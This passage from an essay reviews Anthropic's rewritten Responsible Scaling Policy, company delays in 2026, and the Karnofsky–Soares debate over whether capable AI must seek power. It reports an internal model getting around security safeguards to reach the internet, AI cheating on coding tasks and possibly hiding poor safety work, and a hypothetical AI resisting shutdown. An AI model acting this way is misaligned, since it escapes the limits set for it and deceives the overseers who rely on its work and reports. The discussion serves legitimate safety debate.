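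The policy nevertheless changed what Anthropic did. Its security team said it needed more staff to meet the requirements, and got them. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what the AI answers, because the policy required strong protection against people trying to extract help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection without the policy, since the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is less sure that this was the best use of so much effort.

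### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It now recommended the strictest safeguards, including security strong enough to stop state-backed theft of its model weights, for the whole industry, and would adopt them itself only if others did or if it had a clear lead. It kept its existing protections. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals, on which it would grade itself. If a competitor had better safeguards at a similar cost, Anthropic would try to match them.

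Karnofsky had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this policy. He had pushed for the change for about a year, led the rewriting, and accepts significant responsibility for it. His main reason is that a target must be ambitious but achievable to motivate a company. The third level had been achievable, at least on one reading. The fourth and fifth seemed to require stopping state-backed attackers within about two years, which he thought impossible without a pause that might last years. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that the deadline never arrived.

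The threat of a pause also distorted judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have hurt Anthropic badly for little public benefit, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that the model had not. Karnofsky does not think they made any unreasonable decisions. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its newest model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Version 3.0 removed the threshold, which gives critics a very clear example of a requirement being dropped as it came due. Anthropic had, however, published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway.

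Anthropic (2026) gave a further reason in its announcement. It had expected that when a model reached a threshold, it could show other companies and governments that the danger was real. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, which undermined any claim that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. By the time a longer laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available. Karnofsky thinks a company that stopped while the evidence was this unclear would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

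Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, initially disliked the change but came to accept it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an open admission to a promise it would not keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also think other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added disclosure. Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only for exceptionally capable models and heavily redacted reports, which they say leaves Anthropic "grading its own homework". They also argue that if competitors' behaviour is the obstacle, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

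Others saw a breach of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the rewrite as a set of broken commitments and quoted Yudkowsky saying that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. One commenter under Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees insisting that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Karnofsky replies that the text always allowed for revision, though he grants that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was binding. That misunderstanding helped the company with both recruits and critics while it lasted.

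Much of this matches the standard he imagined in 2023, which a company could abandon as long as it disclosed doing so. He did not foresee how painful revision would be. He writes that he would have proposed something far less ambitious if he had known people would treat changes as dishonourable. Their anger suggests that a voluntary policy can bind a company more tightly than he had assumed, even though the most demanding promise was still dropped.

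### The new policy in its first year

Anthropic has since made further revisions, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026. The Roadmap has had some success. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, but it had said it was only moderately confident of succeeding.

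The Risk Reports did less well on the more important question of how much Anthropic's AI research was accelerating. METR reviewed the August 2026 report and concluded in November that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. Self-reporting had failed in the way Williams and Freund feared, although outsiders discovered this only because Anthropic had let them look. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Under version 3.0 of the policy, meeting that threshold committed the company to pursuing the relevant goals on its own Roadmap but did not require a pause.

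Yet companies did hold back in 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. That same month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had argued a pause by one company would merely change who leads, but in November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

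These decisions are good evidence for Karnofsky's view that companies will make some sacrifices without a rigid rule. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay, which suggests that investors did not mind. But Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", which suggests that the sacrifices companies will make are small. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

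### What governments copied

Karnofsky's hope that governments would borrow from the companies has partly come true. Williams and Freund say the frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. All three require leading developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky says lawmakers have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set conditions.

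He says this is because regulators find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, easy measures can become law fairly readily, but a company that drops a burdensome promise also removes the precedent for requiring it of everyone. Amodei now wants federal legislation to include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant as a small first example. The proposals before Congress are more demanding. In December 2026 the news site Transformer described three, none yet law, that would let the government block dangerous models.

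## Why do more pessimistic researchers expect modest measures to fail?

The sacrifices AI companies made in 2026 were small. The value of small sacrifices depends partly on how close humanity already is to safety, and Yudkowsky's logistic success curve gives a way to calculate that value. On the curve, effort raises the log-odds of survival at a steady rate, so each safety measure multiplies the odds of survival by some factor.

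A measure that multiplies the odds of survival by 1.5 would raise a 50% chance to 60%, because the odds would go from 1:1 to 1.5:1. It would raise a 0.1% chance to only about 0.15%.

| Chance of survival at the start | After one measure | After ten measures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 5.5% |

Even the bottom row gives some reason to adopt modest measures. The tenth measure adds about 1.75 percentage points, 35 times as much as the first, and seventeen would bring the chance to roughly 50%. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky could therefore accept the same curve and disagree only about where humanity stands on it. But they could also disagree about whether each measure multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten measures that do nothing about the thing that will kill people would leave the odds unchanged.

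In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that, as he understood the pessimists' view, the good things people do would not raise their chance of survival at all until they passed a critical threshold and became safe. He said he had tried hard to understand this view and had failed. His best guess was that pessimists expect AI to maximise something. It would then remake the world either into exactly what people want or into something else, killing everyone, so a half-successful safety measure would not help.

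He thinks this ignores the huge gap between AI that is only misaligned, for instance caring more about fun and less about health than its developers intended, and AI that seeks power. Humans have plenty of ugly drives, yet most do useful work and few try to seize power. More intelligent people don't seem more single-minded to him. An AI might likewise want some things its developers dislike but also have a strong drive to be honest. And if an AI never gets a good opportunity to take over, it won't try, so training will never reward it for trying.

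If Karnofsky is right, safety comes in degrees, and each reduction in an AI's incentive to scheme helps a little. His comparison with humans works best for AI of roughly human ability, and he concedes that a far more capable AI might see people the way people see ants.

### Must capable AI seek power?

Soares had already given Karnofsky a reason to expect even well-meant training to produce power-seeking AI. In late 2022, he read drafts of Karnofsky's articles on AI risk and told him they left out one of the main difficulties of alignment. They argued about it on Slack, and *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) summarizes the exchange. Soares reviewed the full summary.

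The two agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful, seeks things like resources and protection from shutdown, and does not reliably avoid obviously dangerous acts, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that companies will probably end up with such an AI if they push for ever more creative work and mostly reward results. They disagreed about whether gentler training could produce an AI that was both safe and very useful.

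Karnofsky proposed an imaginary training run that he considered well towards the safe end of the range. A company builds a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Pretraining alone makes the model capable of solving alignment with little human help. The company then uses only about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to get the model to act exactly as a particular alignment researcher would, even on problems unlike any in its training. Nobody pushes the model to be ambitious, and there are few chances to reward deception by mistake. Both men agreed that a fully faithful imitation of the researcher would be safe.

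If this run had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI, Karnofsky would think humanity might get lucky with more realistic methods too, and that extra precautions could improve its odds. If the chance was 10% or less, he would think people needed a major advance, such as a breakthrough in interpretability or a new way of training.

Soares thinks the model would become dangerous before it became a good enough imitation. Early in training, it learns shallow facts about the researcher, whom the summary calls Alice, such as that her favourite colour is blue and that when she finishes examining one neuron in a network she starts on another. These facts aren't enough to predict what Alice does once she has decoded every neuron and must work out how they fit together. For that, the model needs something like her habits of thought. She asks what she is really trying to achieve, gathers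 knowledge that may be useful later, and finds ways around obstacles. A model without these habits would wander aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again. But the same habits serve almost any goal, so a model that learns them has learned to seek power.

One researcher illustrated this in a comment about spending several weeks trying to prove something that turned out to be false. The natural next step was to ask why they had wanted the result and how else to get the same benefit. An AI that treats its instructions this way will tend to look for loopholes. But the commenter put much less weight on the argument than Soares did.

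Soares also argues that the model would learn to avoid plainly dangerous acts much more slowly. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals and overcoming obstacles, but less of it explains why decent people hold back. Even if Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would not help her. The model can therefore predict her behaviour well without learning her real values. When it later works on unfamiliar problems, it will correct its mistakes about how to get things done because they lead to failures, but nothing similar will correct its mistakes about what is off limits.

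Karnofsky doubts both parts of the argument. He suspects that a realistic amount of training could teach an AI not to do egregiously awful things, which is much easier than teaching it to share human values. He also thinks an AI could do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many ways and hardly reflecting on its goals. He considers this second doubt more important because, if good research did require a lot of reflection, the AI would end up in such strange situations that he would find it much less plausible that its restraint would hold.

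Soares was about 85% confident in his view. Karnofsky thought that someone who had worked through the question in much more detail might reasonably reach 70%, but he was not confident that Soares had thought about it as well as Soares believed. Soares said his confidence came from a kind of game he played against himself, though he suspected this was a frustrating answer. One player describes a way the AI might go wrong after training, the other names something in the training data that would have corrected it, and they continue until one of them has to say something far-fetched. One reader tried the game alone in the comments on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* and moved slightly towards Karnofsky, but thought the player describing failures might have won with more expertise.

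Another commenter argued that language models had already undermined Soares's view, since even GPT-2 was evidence that a large collection of rules of thumb could do mental work without plotting. Someone replied that Soares would say those models were harmless only because they were not yet very good at thinking.

A later reviewer on LessWrong, writing after OpenAI had announced its reasoning models o1 and o3, thought neither side had a "slam dunk case" but was more critical of Karnofsky. The reviewer argued that a model that copied a person well enough would also copy what that person would do with unlimited power, and plenty of people would abuse it. Karnofsky's position therefore seemed to require an imitation good enough to be useful but too poor to be dangerous, and the reviewer was not sure one could exist. Games played in one's head are weak support for 85% confidence, but Karnofsky's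 doubts also rest largely on his intuitions about how creative work happens.

### Many routes to failure

Soares added that his near-certainty of doom came from "doom being disjunctive", meaning that there are many separate routes to it, rather than from this argument alone. This helps explain why he expects so little from modest measures. Suppose survival means getting past five independent obstacles, with a one-in-four chance at each. The overall chance is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, and a measure that doubles the chance at one obstacle raises it only to about 0.2%.

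The obstacles may not be independent, though. In 2025 Karnofsky agreed with Wiblin that AIs safe enough to be useful could help solve the remaining problems, so getting past the first obstacle would improve the odds of getting past the others.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI suddenly becomes able to master fields far outside its training but its good behaviour does not carry over. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons work everywhere, but nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards human ones. He imagines a company whose AIs answer moral questions well and let operators remove them from video games, so the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one AI goes through this change and starts to resist shutdown, because staying switched on helps with whatever it is pursuing.

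If he is right, modest measures could even do harm, because AIs would score better and better on alignment tests before the leap, giving people a false sense of security. His prediction is also hard to test. He admits that most of the early warning he expects is evidence people have already seen, so today's sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, discussed other researchers' proposals through imaginary dialogues, which he warned might misrepresent their views. He thought that training AI to be truthful assumed someone already knew how to make a trait survive a leap in capabilities. He also argued that a second AI trained to report what the first one knows might stop understanding it just when it mattered. In his view, dividing the work among narrow AIs would leave them either too weak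 to help or general enough to pose the same alignment problem. He wanted more interpretability research but thought most of it was not ambitious enough.

Soares did not object to simple precautions. He called having an AI ask for guidance when its data are ambiguous a shallow idea, but said it would be embarrassing not to try it. He considered alignment a normal scientific problem rather than an extraordinarily hard one, but thought hardly anyone was working on it, and he predicted "death by problem not assailed". He would have started to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people had been pursuing a hundred fairly independent attempts at the core problem, even while expecting each attempt to fail.

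A researcher behind one of the proposals replied that the argument was too vague to guide research, because Soares had not described how an AI might think after the leap or why a particular safety method would stop working. That objection seems fair, since developers can check a method against a specific failure, but it is hard to see how they could prepare for one that nobody can describe.

### A worldwide halt

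By 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky were asking governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building it with methods and knowledge like today's would kill everyone on Earth. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they can practise only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and their methods then have to work the first time on one that could. Soares and Yudkowsky also reject the hope that AI will solve alignment for us, because an AI clever enough to do that would already be too dangerous to trust.

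Soares and Yudkowsky want an international treaty to monitor all computing power that could train or run more advanced AI. They suggest limiting anyone outside the monitored sites to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban research into more efficient AI and want countries to be willing to enforce the treaty by force. In 2022 Soares had written that good enough global coordination would be a way to win, but that it could not be done. His later support for a treaty probably comes more from despair about technical work than from new confidence in governments.

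According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the book deeply flawed but agreed that nobody can rule out AI going rogue and that nobody has solved alignment. Karnofsky could accept both points and still favour modest measures. The case for a halt also depends on the claim that people can learn too little about stronger AIs from experience with weaker ones.

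### Can AI do alignment research safely?

In their 2023 exchange, Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by methods much like those of the time did really useful alignment research and everyone was still alive. At least some of these AIs would also have to still seem silly in many ways or show little sign of reflecting on their goals. At a minimum, AI would have to be the main contributor to a paper about as impressive as the weaker entries on a list of alignment papers Karnofsky gave. The paper would have to show that the AI could engage seriously with the problem and get beyond what people already knew.

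Karnofsky said he would change his mind if nothing like this happened even though AIs were fairly often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*. AI has since done original work of that quality in mathematics, so if comparable alignment research fails to follow, that should count against his view. Soares was less hopeful about getting clear evidence, because people have often put their hopes in alignment work that he considers worthless. He and Karnofsky might each take the same paper as support for their own view.

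METR tentatively attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI assistance, which suggests that AI is already useful in research. But the speed-up was in making models more capable. It doesn't show whether AI can work out how to proceed when there is no plan left to follow and nobody has set the next task, which is the ability Soares had in mind.

The test is also harder to interpret than it was in 2023, because reinforcement learning now plays a much larger part in training. Even a breakthrough by AI would therefore be weak evidence about the gentle methods the two men discussed.

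The cheating on coding tasks that Karnofsky described in 2025 is a problem for his plan even if Soares is wrong, though it doesn't show that capable AI must seek power. Karnofsky's hopes for the human-level period depend on AIs doing a great deal of safety research well. An AI could make that research unreliable without wanting power, by doing the work badly and hiding the fact.

A commenter on Karnofsky's playbook raised a related worry that applies even if AI is not misaligned. Safe human-level-ish AI might be much better at speeding up capabilities research than at developing the next generation of alignment methods or helping people cooperate. Humanity would then gain opportunities for serious mistakes faster than the wisdom to avoid them. The commenter suggested research on making AI better at philosophy. Karnofsky agreed that this was a major concern and thought adapted versions of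 his four measures could help. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses whether AI's wisdom must lag behind its abilities in coding, maths and science.

Good judgement is harder to check than the short tasks on which companies have mostly trained AI, so there is some reason to expect AI's judgement to improve more slowly. In 2025 Karnofsky said AI usually failed to impress him because it was getting better at coding and not at the things he wanted to use it for. If that continues, AI will help capabilities researchers more than safety researchers unless companies deliberately put more AI labour into safety.
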